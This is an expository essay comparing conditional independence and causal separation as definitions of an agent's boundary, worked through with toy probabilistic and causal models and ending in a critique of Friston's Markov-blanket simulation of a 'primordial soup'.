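# Where an agent ends: conditional independence and causal separation as definitions of agent boundaries

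## What do conditional independence and causal separation mean?

An agent's boundary separates the agent, which may be an organism, a person or a machine, from its environment. For most purposes, it is enough to treat the skin or the casing as the boundary. But researchers in theoretical neuroscience, the philosophy of mind and AI safety have wanted a definition exact enough to apply to a mathematical model, so that they could determine where the agent ends from a description containing only particles, voltages or bits. Most of their attempts are based on two ideas, conditional independence and causal separation.

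A living cell illustrates both conditional independence and causal separation. Its membrane lies between the interior and the surrounding fluid. Suppose a biologist wants to predict the interior's chemistry and already has a full record of the membrane's state, including its voltage, its open channels and the molecules bound to its receptors. If sampling the fluid would not improve her prediction, the membrane is a boundary in a probabilistic sense. Now suppose she holds the membrane in one state and changes the fluid. If no change to the fluid affects the interior, the membrane is a boundary in a causal sense, because any influence from outside has to pass through it.

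For a cell, the two tests may well pick out the same boundary, but they make different claims. Conditional independence means that once an observer knows Z, finding X does not change their belief about Y. Causal separation means that once an experimenter holds Z constant, changing X does not change Y. *Axioms of causal relevance* (Galles and Pearl, 1997) draws this distinction between finding X and changing X.

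### Conditional independence

A random variable is a quantity that can take any of several values, each with some probability. It can record whether an event happens (1 for yes, 0 for no) or measure something, such as a temperature. Let V stand for the variables inside the agent, E for those in its environment and S for the candidate boundary, with small letters for their values. P(V | S=s) is then the probability distribution of V for someone who has learned that S has the value s. V and E are conditionally independent given S if

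P(V | S=s, E=e) = P(V | S=s)

for all values s and e that can occur together. Once S is known, learning E does not change the probabilities of V. Philosophers often say that S "screens off" E from V, a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces to Hans Reichenbach. An equivalent way to write the condition is P(V, E | S) = P(V | S) × P(E | S), which makes it plain that the relation is symmetric: if E carries no further news about V, then V carries none about E.

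A toy cell illustrates this with numbers. Let E be 1 if nutrient is plentiful outside and 0 if it is scarce, with equal probability. The membrane's receptors, S, match E 90% of the time, and the interior, V, matches S 90% of the time, with independent errors. If we know only E, the probability that V=1 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 when nutrient is plentiful and 0.18 when it is scarce, so E is quite informative about V. But if we already know that S=1, the probability that V=1 is 0.9, and learning E doesn't change it.

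Conditional mutual information turns this yes-or-no property into a quantity. It is

I(V;E|S) = Σ P(v, e, s) log₂ [ P(v | s, e) / P(v | s) ],

with the sum running over all combinations of values. The fraction compares the two sides of the definition above. Where they agree it equals 1 and its logarithm is 0, and Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, note that the whole sum is zero exactly when V and E are conditionally independent given S. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. In the toy cell the inside and the outside share about 0.32 bits as long as S is unknown, and none once it is known.

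### Reading independence off a graph

With three variables one can check independence by hand. With thirty one needs a picture, and the usual picture is a Bayesian network: a set of variables joined by arrows that never lead round in a circle, together with a probability table for each variable given its parents, the variables whose arrows point at it. Multiplying the tables gives the joint distribution, the probability of every combination of values:

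P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of vₙ).

Galles and Pearl use an example with five variables. The season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on, rain and the sprinkler both affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. With four seasons and yes-or-no values for everything else, listing all the joint probabilities would take 63 independent numbers, while the network takes 17. The network needs fewer because some arrows between variables are missing, and each missing arrow represents an independence.

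Three small patterns account for all of these independences. In a *chain*, such as sprinkler → wet → slippery, the ends are correlated but become independent once the middle is known. If we know that the pavement is wet, knowing whether the sprinkler was on doesn't help predict how slippery it is. The same happens in a *fork*, such as rain ← season → sprinkler. Rain and the sprinkler are correlated only because both depend on the season, so within a given season neither is evidence about the other.

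The *collider*, rain → wet ← sprinkler, works the other way round. *Causal Inference Sequence Part II* illustrates it with a thought experiment of Pearl's in which a sprinkler comes on at random, regardless of the weather. Suppose rain and the sprinkler each occur half the time, independently, and either one wets the ground. Someone who finds the ground wet has three equally likely cases to consider (rain alone, sprinkler alone, both), so she gives rain a probability of 2/3. If she then sees that the sprinkler is off, the probability of rain rises to 1, and if she sees that it is on, the probability falls to 1/2. Rain and the sprinkler were independent, but learning their common effect made each informative about the other. Learning a consequence of that effect, such as a slippery pavement, would do the same to a lesser degree.

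The general rule for reading a graph is *d-separation* (the d is for "directional"). Take any route from A to B along the arrows, ignoring which way they point. A set S blocks the route if at least one of these holds somewhere along it:

- a node on the route is in S, and the arrows do not meet head to head there;
- the arrows do meet head to head at a node, and neither that node nor any of its descendants is in S.

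S d-separates A from B if it blocks every route between them. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved in 1988, and Ay and Polani restate, that S d-separates A from B exactly when A and B are independent given S under *all* the probability tables one could attach to the graph. The condition covers all tables because one particular set can produce further independences that the arrows alone do not imply.

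Pearl's Markov blanket follows from this rule. The blanket of a node is the smallest set of other nodes that makes it independent of everything else in the network, and it consists of the node's parents, its children, and its children's other parents. For rain in the pavement example, that means the season (parent), the wet pavement (child) and the sprinkler (the child's other parent). The sprinkler is included even though no arrow joins it to rain, because the wet pavement is a collider, and knowing that the pavement is wet makes the sprinkler informative about rain. Slipperiness is outside the blanket. In *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues identify the blanket of a node x₁₀ in a network of 20 variables. Its parents are x₄ and x₅, its children are x₁₅ and x₁₆, and the children's other parents are x₉ and x₁₁. Given those six, x₁₀ is independent of the remaining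 thirteen.

"The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" uses the term *Pearl blanket* for a Markov blanket treated as a feature of a model, a tool for simplifying calculations. It uses *Friston blanket*, after the neuroscientist Karl Friston, for a Markov blanket that someone takes to be a real boundary in the world.

The idea of a Markov blanket extends from a node to an agent by replacing the single node with a region of the graph. *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* describes such a blanket as a set of nodes that "probabilistically insulates" one part of a graph from another. This set need not be a physical surface. In *Markov blankets in the brain*, Hipólito, Ramstead and colleagues (2020) treat voltages, not the cell membrane, as the blanket of a neuron. Some writers want more from a boundary than insulation. Andrew Critch, whose *«Boundaries», Part 3a* aims at a definition that would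 serve both AI safety and biology, proposes an "approximate directed (dynamic) Markov blanket". He includes "directed" because an agent has inputs and outputs, which are causal notions that conditional independence alone cannot define.

### Interventions and causal separation

The arrows of a Bayesian network don't have to represent causes. The toy cell's probabilities fit the graph E → S → V, but with recalculated tables they fit V → S → E equally well, and no amount of passively observing the three variables would distinguish the two graphs. In a *causal graph*, an arrow from X to Y means that X influences Y directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "directly" is relative to the variables in the graph, because adding a variable that carries the influence from X to Y makes X an indirect cause.

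Causal arrows get their meaning from the idea of an intervention. An intervention on X, written do(X=x), sets X to x from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it and leaving every other mechanism unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows that point into X. In the formula for the joint distribution, it deletes the table for X given its parents and sets X to x in the other tables. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, define a *causal* Bayesian network as one for which this procedure gives the correct joint distribution under every intervention.

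Galles and Pearl's sprinkler example shows how intervening differs from observing. Someone who finds the sprinkler on can infer that the season is probably dry and that it probably has not rained. Someone who turns it on can infer neither, though she should expect a wet pavement in both cases. The same is true of the toy cell if its arrows run from the outside in. Finding the receptors in state 1 raises the probability of plentiful nutrient from 0.5 to 0.9. Forcing them into state 1 leaves it at 0.5, because changing the receptors does not change the nutrient supply.

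The two criteria for a boundary can now stand next to each other. S is a boundary on the probabilistic account if

P(V | S=s, E=e) = P(V | S=s),

and on the causal account if

P(V | do(S=s), do(E=e)) = P(V | do(S=s)) and
P(E | do(S=s), do(V=v)) = P(E | do(S=s)).

The causal criterion needs two lines because influence, unlike information, has a direction. Turning on a sprinkler wets the pavement, but pouring water on the pavement doesn't affect the sprinkler. A membrane could therefore block all influence from outside while letting some influence from the interior bypass it, and only the line about E would fail. The toy cell satisfies both lines. With S forced to 1, the probability that V=1 is 0.9 under any intervention on the nutrient, and the probability that nutrient is plentiful is 0.5 under any intervention on the interior.

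The two criteria also cover different cases. Conditional probabilities are defined only for combinations of values that sometimes occur. Ay and Polani observe that interventional probabilities are defined for every combination, because they come from the mechanisms rather than from observed frequencies. The causal criterion therefore covers how the interior would behave with a membrane state and a fluid that never occur together in nature. This makes it informative about tampering and accidents, but also harder to check. Applying it also requires deciding which physical actions count as do(S=s), which is the subject of *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025).

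A weaker causal criterion would require only that V have the same distribution under do(E=0) as under do(E=1), with S held fixed. Galles and Pearl use a small model to show that this is a different condition. A coin U lands 0 or 1, X copies U, and Y is 1 when X and U agree and 0 otherwise. Without intervention, X always agrees with U, so Y is always 1. If someone forces X to be either 0 or 1, X agrees with U half the time, so Y is 1 with probability 0.5. Which value X is forced to take makes no difference to Y, but forcing X at all makes a large difference. The weaker condition would therefore class X as irrelevant to Y, while the criterion above would not. The criterion above seems right for boundaries, because an interior that reacts when someone takes control of its surroundings is open to influence from them.

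The graph test for causal separation is simpler than d-separation. Ay and Polani show that, with S held fixed, intervening on E makes no difference to V under any of the probability tables a graph allows if and only if every *directed* path from E to V goes through S. A directed path follows the arrows forward the whole way. Routes that run backwards up an arrow to a common cause, or whose arrows meet head to head at a common effect, do not count, because influence does not travel along them. Information can travel along these routes, so d-separation has to check them too.

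### Feedback loops

All of this assumes that no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. Real cells violate this assumption. The interior makes the membrane's proteins, the membrane lets in ions that alter the interior, and the cell changes the fluid it lives in.

The standard remedy, which Bruineberg and colleagues mention in a footnote, is to give each variable a time index. Instead of one node V and one node S with arrows both ways, the graph has V₀, V₁, V₂ and S₀, S₁, S₂, with an arrow from V₀ to S₁, another from S₁ to V₂, and so on. Every arrow now points from an earlier moment to a later one, so no circle can form. But "the membrane" is now a row of nodes, so anyone claiming that it separates inside from outside has to specify which moments of the membrane they know or hold fixed, and which moments of the inside and outside they mean.

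Galles and Pearl instead allow loops, provided the equations have exactly one solution for every setting of the background conditions. This approach suits a system that has settled into equilibrium. It excludes a pair of switches that each stay on as long as the other is on, because the equations allow both switches to be on or both to be off. Which state they are in depends on the past, so a model of the switches has to include their previous state.

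### The causal Markov condition and faithfulness

Conditional independence is defined in terms of probabilities, and causal separation in terms of interventions. Two assumptions connect the criteria, both about how a causal graph relates to observed probabilities.

The *causal Markov condition* states that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything except its direct and indirect effects. Under this condition, a causal graph is also a Bayesian network, and d-separation in the graph implies independence in the data. Galles and Pearl tie the condition to a requirement that the unmodelled disturbances acting on different variables be independent of one another. If the temperature of the room affects both the cell's interior and the fluid, and the graph omits temperature, then inside and outside will be correlated in a way that no arrow accounts for. Adding temperature to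 the graph fixes this, but the modeller has to know that temperature affects both.

*Faithfulness* is the converse assumption, that the data contain no independences except those that follow from the graph. It fails if, for instance, the environment affects the interior by two routes whose effects exactly cancel. *Graphical Causal Models* says such a failure requires an "elaborate conspiracy" among the probabilities, which almost any change to them would destroy. Galles and Pearl make a similar assumption about causation, called *stability*. If X makes no difference to Y, this must be due to the pattern of arrows and remain true under any change to the equations that preserves the pattern. In a stable model, X is causally irrelevant to Y with Z held fixed exactly when Z lies on every directed path from X to Y.

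Given both assumptions, conditional independence implies causal separation. If V and E are independent given S, then by faithfulness S d-separates them, so it blocks every path between them, including the directed ones. No arrows meet head to head on a directed path, so S can block it only by lying on it. S therefore lies on every directed path from E to V and from V to E, which in a causal network is enough to satisfy both lines of the causal criterion. Causal separation does not imply conditional independence, because S can lie on every directed path and still leave open a path through a common cause. Inside and outside then remain correlated although neither influences the other.

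## How can the two come apart?

Four small models are enough to show that conditional independence and causal separation can differ. As before, V is the inside of a candidate agent, E is its surroundings, and S is the candidate boundary.

### Dependence without influence

V and E each copy the result of a fair coin toss C, correctly with probability 0.9 and with independent errors. The graph is V ← C → E. V and E agree when both copies are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and their mutual information is about 0.32 bits. Someone who observes V=1 should raise her probability that E=1 from 0.5 to 0.82, but if she sets V to 1 herself, she should leave it at 0.5 because no arrow leads out of V. Two copies of one program have this structure, as do a person's choice and a prediction of it based on facts that also influenced the choice.

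The causal account accepts even an empty S, because neither V nor E influences the other. The probabilistic account requires S to contain C, wherever C is. Suppose C is day or night, and both a cell's chemistry (V) and the algae around it (E) follow the daylight. A boundary that makes them independent has to include the time of day, or a membrane that registers it exactly. If the membrane registers it with only 90% accuracy, V and E still share about 0.09 bits of information given the membrane's state, even though neither influences the other.

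Reichenbach's common cause principle generalises the example. It holds that if two events are positively correlated and neither causes the other, they have an earlier common cause that makes each more likely and screens them off from each other (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, 2020). Reichenbach's illustration was a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat together. Suppose the food is tainted one time in ten. Tainted food makes each actor ill with probability 0.8, and otherwise each is ill with probability 0.1. Each is then ill 17% of the time. Both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with about 2.9% if the illnesses were independent. If there are two common causes, knowing one still leaves the correlation produced by the other, so a probabilistic boundary has to include both.

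Some correlations may have no common cause that screens them off. The encyclopedia describes a factory imagined by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, in which a process makes a chemical with probability 0.8, by pure chance, and releases a pollutant exactly when it makes the chemical. The two appear together 80% of the time, against 64% if they were independent, and no earlier fact accounts for the difference. Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists. A more ordinary problem is that quantities can be dependent by definition. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) points out that the hours a person spends on work, exercise, sleep and everything else are dependent because they add up to 24, and nobody can change one of them alone. If a modeller defines an agent's inside and outside so that they always add up to a fixed total, no boundary makes them independent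 unless its state already reveals both. The causal criterion doesn't help either, because it assumes that each side can be set separately.

### Influence without dependence

Suppose the outdoor temperature E is 0 or 10 degrees with equal probability. A heater S adds 20 degrees on cold days and 10 on mild ones, and the people in the house add 0 or 2 degrees at random. The indoor temperature V is the sum of the three, so it is 20 or 22 whatever the weather. The graph has three arrows, E → V, E → S and S → V, yet in the records V is independent of both E and S. Someone who had only the records would conclude that heating has no effect on the house. But if an experimenter fixes the heater at 20, the indoor temperature averages 26 degrees, and if they fix it at 10, it averages 16. Economists call this pattern Friedman's thermostat, after Milton Friedman.

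Suppose the heater is the candidate boundary between the interior and the weather. It passes the probabilistic test because, once the heater's output is known, the outdoor temperature E doesn't improve a forecast of the indoor temperature. But it fails the causal test, because raising E from 0 to 10 with the heater fixed at 20 warms the house by ten degrees. The records contain no day with the heater at 20 and E at 10, so the conditional probabilities don't reveal this effect.

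The independence arises because E acts on V by two routes that cancel. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, discusses the linear version, which in the present letters is

S = βE + noise and V = αE + γS + noise.

A one-degree rise in E changes V by α + βγ in total, which is zero when α = −βγ. In the house, α = 1, β = −1 and γ = 1.

Cancellation can also lead to a wrong graph. Suppose there are no people and the heater misses its target by 5 degrees, up or down at random. V is then 15 or 25, and still independent of E. The heater now puts out 15 degrees on some cold days and some mild ones. An observer who sees an output of 15 and then checks the weather can work out the indoor temperature exactly. At the other two outputs, 25 and 5, the weather adds no information. On average, E and V share half a bit of information once she knows S, and none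 before. A collider produces the same pattern, and Weinberger notes that data from cancelling paths fit the false graph E → S ← V, in which the weather has no effect on the interior.

Because the heater makes errors, S now fails the probabilistic test, as it should. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) works through a linear version and finds that, as long as control is imperfect, an analyst who predicts indoor temperature from both the weather and the heater estimates both effects correctly. But the empty boundary still passes the probabilistic test, so an analyst who looks only at the weather and the interior will think the house is sealed.

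The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation is vanishingly unlikely, because the values that satisfy α = −βγ form a surface with no volume in the space of all values. *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* replies that organisms are not drawn at random from that space. Rational numbers are also vanishingly rare among the real numbers, yet people use them all the time. Natural selection favours balanced mechanisms, because animals whose internal chemistry followed their surroundings tended to die. The paper's example is sea slugs that live in estuaries, where salinity varies widely. The salt outside affects the slug's muscle cells in several ways, but two ion pumps together hold the cells' ion balance steady, so internal and external salinity are independent over the range in which the slugs live.

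A heater that responds to the weather produces misleading statistics only if it is carefully calibrated. Many regulators instead measure the quantity they control and correct its errors, which produces such statistics without fine-tuning. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2013) simulates a controller with a perception P, an output O and an outside disturbance D. At every moment P = O + D, and O changes at a rate of −100 × P, so the output keeps moving until P is back at zero. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the correlation was −0.999 between O and D, 0.002 between O and P, and 0.043 between P and D, which Kennaway counts as indistinguishable from zero. D influences O only through P, so the two variables with no direct causal link are almost perfectly correlated, while the directly linked pairs show almost no correlation.

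O and P remain uncorrelated when the controller's settings change, because P is proportional to the rate of change of O. Kennaway proves that, in the long run, a quantity that stays within bounds is uncorrelated with its own rate of change. Zero correlation does not imply independence, and closely spaced measurements can still reveal the link between O and P. In the simpler case of a capacitor's voltage and current, Kennaway finds that even the mutual information disappears when measurements are far enough apart.

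The causal boundary on the input side of Kennaway's controller is the perception P, because the disturbance D doesn't affect the output O if P stays fixed. The present value of P is not a probabilistic boundary, because O equals P − D, so an observer who knows P can calculate O exactly from D. The full history of P does serve as a probabilistic boundary, because O is the accumulated result of past errors and an observer with that history already knows O without being told D.

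This matters for agents because they regulate. A mammal's core temperature looks independent of the weather, while its sweating follows the weather closely. A search for independence could therefore classify the core as insulated and group the sweat glands with the climate. More generally, inferring causal separation from conditional independence requires faithfulness, which regulation can violate, so an independence found in a regulated system is weak evidence that no influence gets through.

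How weak the correlation is depends on how well the regulator works, and over what period. *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) argues that it is a mistake to think of control as keeping variables constant, and many regulators do leave some error. If O were simply −100 × P, then P would settle at D/101. It would move only about a hundredth as much as the disturbance but would still be perfectly correlated with it. This restores faithfulness in principle, but a slightly inaccurate thermometer would hide the correlation. *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* argues that such apparent independences mislead experimenters just as much as real ones, because telling them apart requires already knowing the causal structure.

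Weinberger (2023) sees less of a conflict, since a model of a system in motion and a model of the same system at equilibrium can each be correct at their own time scale, and problems arise from mixing the two. Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, study systems in which a variable reacts to a lasting change and then returns to its old value, and construct graphs both for the causal relations and for the independences at equilibrium. Separating the time scales seems right, but it makes the probabilistic boundary depend on the time scale. The temperature in a well-heated house, for example, might be independent of the weather from day to day but not from minute to minute.

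Regulators are also awkward for the causal account, because an intervention on a controlled variable has to override a system that resists it. Kennaway observes that the experimenter must either overpower the controller, which puts it in an abnormal state, or settle for adding one more disturbance. For example, a candle beside a room's thermostat makes the rest of the room cooler, because the thermostat compensates for the candle's heat. This resistance can help reveal a controller. In the *Test for the Controlled Variable*, which Kennaway takes from the psychologist William Powers, the experimenter disturbs something that ought to change and, if it hardly does, looks for whatever is opposing the change.

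### Common effects

Let V and E be independent fair coin flips, each recorded as 0 or 1, and let S be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match (S = V xor E). The graph is V → S ← E. An observer who knows S and then learns V can work out E with certainty, so given S, V and E share one full bit, the most that two coins can share. If an experimenter sets S instead, the arrows into S disappear, and the probability that E is 1 stays at 0.5 whatever anyone does to V. S therefore passes the causal test but fails the probabilistic one.

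This arrangement is common, because both sides act on most real boundaries. How far a membrane bulges depends on the difference between the pressures inside and outside, so anyone who knows the bulge and the inner pressure can calculate the outer one. On the probabilistic account, adding a variable to a boundary can therefore make the boundary worse. If the xor variable is wrong 10% of the time, V and E share about 0.53 bits of information given S, but none if the observer ignores S. In the graph test for causal separation, adding nodes to S cannot make the boundary worse, because it can only block more directed paths.

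Selection can have the same effect without anyone measuring the boundary. Suppose that no signal passes between V and E, but creatures survive only if the two match. A biologist who studies living specimens will find a perfect match because the mismatched creatures have died, and she may well mistakenly attribute it to perception.

### Same independences, different arrows

Now let S lie between E and V in three different ways. In E → S → V the surroundings act on the boundary and the boundary acts on the inside, as in perception. In E ← S ← V the influence runs outward, as in action. In E ← S → V the boundary drives both sides, as a pacemaker in a cell's membrane might. Let every variable be 1 half the time, and let each arrow join two variables that match 90% of the time. The three graphs then give exactly the same joint distribution, since

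P(e) P(s | e) P(v | s) = P(v) P(s | v) P(e | s) = P(s) P(e | s) P(v | s).

In all three, V and E agree 82% of the time and are independent given S. Interventions tell the graphs apart:

| Graph | P(V=1) after do(E=1) | P(E=1) after do(V=1) | P(E=1) after do(S=1) | P(V=1) after do(S=1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E → S → V | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| E ← S ← V | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| E ← S → V | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

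Graphs that imply the same independences are *Markov equivalent*. Verma and Pearl (1990) showed in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* that acyclic graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures, a condition that *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) restates. The skeleton is the graph without its arrowheads. A v-structure is a collider whose two parents have no arrow between them. The three graphs in the table share the skeleton E – S – V and have no v-structures. The xor graph has the same skeleton but contains a v-structure, so its independences differ.

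According to *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (2025), observing dependence and independence also can't distinguish equivalent graphs that contain hidden common causes or, at least in linear models, feedback loops.

Both criteria accept S as a boundary in all three graphs. But conditional independence doesn't determine which side acts on the other, and an account of agents can hardly do without that. A researcher could not tell from any amount of passive data whether S is a sense organ or a limb, or safely conclude that S is a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns that a variable can meet all of Reichenbach's probabilistic conditions without being a common cause. The middle of a chain is an obvious example.

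Sometimes a further variable settles the direction. Suppose the cell's receptors S respond to temperature W as well as to nutrient E, and that W and E are independent. W and E become dependent given S, so S is a collider between them, meaning both arrows point into S. V is independent of E given S, so S is not a collider between E and V, and the arrow between S and V must run from S to V. A faithful set of records is therefore enough to show that the cell is perceiving. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes how researchers represent such results in general, by drawing the skeleton and directing only the edges that point the same way in every graph of the equivalence class.

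A perfect sensor is enough to violate the faithfulness condition. Suppose the receptors (S) copy the nutrient level (E) exactly, while the interior (V) responds to the nutrient directly through a leak, matching its level 90% of the time. Knowing S determines E, so V and E are trivially independent given S. But the nutrient influences the interior only through the leak. If an experimenter sets S to 1 and E to 0, V is 1 with probability 0.1, whereas setting S alone leaves that probability at 0.5. Janzing and Garrido Mejia point out more generally that when one variable is an exact copy of another, no algorithm can tell from passive observation which of the two causes a third. Finding out requires an intervention that makes the copy and the original differ.

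### When the criteria agree

Conditional independence and causal separation pick out the same boundaries in an acyclic graph if:

- the graph includes every common cause of its variables, and the variables are distinct quantities that one can set separately;
- no influence cancels or hides behind an exact copy, so that both faithfulness and its causal counterpart, stability, hold;
- S blocks every route between V and E that passes through a common cause;
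- knowing S does not open a route between them through a common effect.

Under the first two conditions, conditional independence implies causal separation. Conversely, causal separation in a stable model means that every directed path between V and E passes through S, and the last two conditions ensure that S blocks all other paths. S therefore d-separates V from E, so by the causal Markov condition V and E are independent given S.

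An engineer can meet the fourth condition by giving the boundary separate sensors and effectors, so that only the surroundings act on the sensors and only the interior acts on the effectors. No part of the boundary is then a common effect of the two sides. This works in a graph where each variable appears once. In a system that runs continuously, a sensor's present state also depends on its own past, which may have affected the interior. This can reopen a path of dependence between the interior and the surroundings.

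## Does a Markov blanket mark the edge of a living thing?

The most ambitious use of Markov blankets, in the *free energy principle*, also starts from separate sensors and effectors. Karl Friston and his colleagues first developed this mathematical framework for brains and later extended it to living things in general. In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) argues that Markov blankets are almost inevitable wherever things influence each other only at short range, and that any stable system with a blanket will appear to act to preserve itself. If he is right, a biologist could find the edge of an organism by looking for its blanket.

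### From persistence to inference

Friston sorts states into four groups. *Internal* states belong to the agent's interior, *external* states belong to its surroundings, and *sensory* and *active* states make up the blanket between them. External states influence sensory states, which influence internal states. Internal states influence active states, which influence external states. Internal states do not directly influence sensory states, and external states do not directly influence active states. Friston suggests that in a cell, the membrane might supply the sensory states and the protein filaments beneath it the active states.

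The argument also assumes that the system is *ergodic*, meaning that the share of time it spends in each state approaches a fixed value over a long enough period. Those shares can then serve as probabilities. A living cell keeps returning to a narrow range of temperatures and concentrations, so states in that range are probable and others are not. The *surprise* of a state is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a system that avoids improbable states keeps its average surprise low.

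*Variational free energy* adds a second term to surprise. With s, a, v and e for sensory, active, internal and external states, it is

F = −log₂ P(s, a, v) + D[ q(e) ‖ P(e | s, a, v) ].

Here q is a probability distribution over external states that an observer reads off the interior, as if the interior's state recorded a belief. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far that belief is from the correct conditional probabilities. It is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. In the toy cell, the receptors match the nutrient 90% of the time. This example counts only the receptors' surprise. They are in state 1 half the time, so that state has a surprise of 1 bit. If the interior's state then stands for a 0.9 probability of plentiful nutrient, which is correct, free energy is also 1 bit. If it stands for 0.5, free energy is about 1.74 bits.

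Friston argues that in an ergodic system with a blanket, the internal and active states move on average towards more probable states, and that one can describe this movement as reducing free energy. The interior will therefore appear to infer what lies outside, and its actions will appear to aim at keeping the system intact. This is a claim about how an observer can describe the system, and many things fit the description. Bruineberg and colleagues mention one example, an engine coupled to a centrifugal governor, which Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020) worked through.

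Later, in 2018, Allen and Friston wrote that a system's very existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket" (quoted by Bruineberg and colleagues). Friston's own example of a candle flame makes this hard to accept. He holds that a flame cannot have a Markov blanket, because the gas streaming from its surface destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost at once. Yet a flame can keep its shape for hours, so either a thing can persist without a blanket, or the flame has a blanket whose molecules keep changing.

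### The primordial soup

To show Markov blankets emerging, Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 particles, each standing for something like a large molecule. Each particle has a position, a velocity and three electrochemical quantities that fluctuate chaotically. It affects the electrochemical state of any particle within one unit of distance. Particles also repel each other strongly at close range and attract each other weakly when their electrochemical states are similar. Friction slows them, and a pull towards the centre keeps them together. Friston picked a third of the particles at random and made them "closed", so that they respond to their neighbours' electrochemical states but don't influence those states.

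He let the soup run for 2,048 simulated seconds and then looked for a blanket in three steps.

1. He recorded which particles had influenced which during the last 256 seconds, in a table A with a row and a column for each particle. An entry in column i and row j means that i affected j at least once.
2. He calculated B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The three terms pick out a particle's children, its parents and its children's other parents. The principal eigenvector of B gives each particle a score, which is high if the particle has many links to other high-scoring particles. Friston defined the eight highest scorers as internal.
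3. He multiplied B by the list of internal particles to get their blanket. Blanket particles that external particles influence are sensory, and the rest are active.

In Friston's plot, the eight internal particles sit close together, surrounded by the 38 blanket particles, and the active particles lie beneath the sensory ones. He compares this to a cell whose internal skeleton supports the receptors in its membrane. The remaining 82 particles are external.

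A simpler case suggests that much of this picture comes from the procedure. Imagine a long row of numbered particles, each influencing only its immediate neighbours. If particles 5 and 6 are declared internal, their parents and children are 4 and 7, and the other parents of 4 and 7 are 3 and 8, so the blanket is {3, 4, 7, 8}. It encloses the inside, as would the blanket of any other adjacent pair away from the ends of the row. When influence is short-range and the inside is compact, the blanket has to be a shell.

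The layers follow too. Particles 3 and 8 are sensory because they have external neighbours, and 4 and 7 are active because they don't. But the sensory particles have no internal neighbours, so any influence that reaches particle 5 from the left comes through particle 4, an active particle that is supposed to carry influence outward. The soup differs slightly because its closed particles receive influence without returning it. An active particle there can directly affect an external one only if that one is closed, since any other external particle would affect the active one in return and so make it sensory.

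Friston also found it interesting that no simulation produced a closed internal particle. The scoring makes this likely, because a particle that influences nothing has no children and so has fewer links.

Friston also tested whether the electrochemical activity of the internal particles predicted the movement of the external ones, and repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time as a control. Five of the 82 external particles were more predictable than the most predictable one in the control. Friston puts the probability of this by chance at 0.00052. A binomial calculation with a 1-in-82 chance for each particle gives about 0.003 for five or more, and even that assumes that the particles move independently, which they do not. The test shows only that inside and outside are dependent. A Markov blanket requires them to be independent once the blanket's state is known,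 and Friston does not measure this.

In the other test, he stopped the sensory, active or internal particles from influencing the electrochemical states of their neighbours, and followed the soup for another 512 seconds. Without this intervention, the cluster kept its shape. When he did this to the active particles, the soup expelled them and the sensory particles moved into the interior. When he did it to the internal particles, they escaped through the blanket.

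The lesions are good evidence that the cluster holds together because its members influence each other, but weaker evidence that it has a boundary. Attraction in the soup depends on particles having similar electrochemical states, so closing particles probably weakens the attraction that binds them. Friston reports no comparison in which he closed a similar number of external particles. To test causal separation, one would hold the blanket fixed, change the outside and see whether the inside responds.

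### Naming the inside first

Bruineberg and colleagues question several steps in the same simulation, including the choice of which couplings to count. The table A records electrochemical influence, although the particles also push and pull each other mechanically. Friston's partial answer is that both kinds of influence depend on the particles' positions and so share one table. But a closed particle still pushes its neighbours, even though its column in the table contains only zeros.

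Bruineberg and colleagues add that a different threshold for counting two particles as linked would give a very different table. The length of the recording also matters, because one contact in 256 seconds is enough for a link. A longer recording could only add links, which could only enlarge the blanket around a given set of internal particles.

The rule for finding a blanket also needs an inside to start from. In their network of 20 variables, Bruineberg and colleagues show that choosing x₉ instead of x₁₀ as the internal node gives a different blanket, and nothing in the graph favours either choice. In the soup, the eigenvector finds a densely linked region, but Friston decided that the inside should have eight members. If he had chosen nine or thirty, the procedure would have given a different inside and a different blanket.

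Friston accepts that a system can have many blankets. An animal's blanket encloses the blankets of its organs, which enclose those of their cells. He conjectures that living things are the systems whose blankets have the lowest entropy, meaning that the blankets' states vary least, but adds that low entropy can't be enough to make something alive, because a petrified stone has low entropy too.

One commentator on the critique replied that nobody should expect a general theory of agents to provide a single boundary, and that relying on extra assumptions is neither arbitrary nor a reason to regard blankets as mere tools. The first point seems right. A liver cell is part of a liver, which is part of an animal, and a theory that gave a boundary to only one of them would be a poor one. But half a liver cell also has a Markov blanket, and so does a cell taken together with a patch of the fluid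 beside it. Because the criterion rejects hardly any candidates, telling organisms from arbitrary regions depends almost entirely on the extra assumptions.

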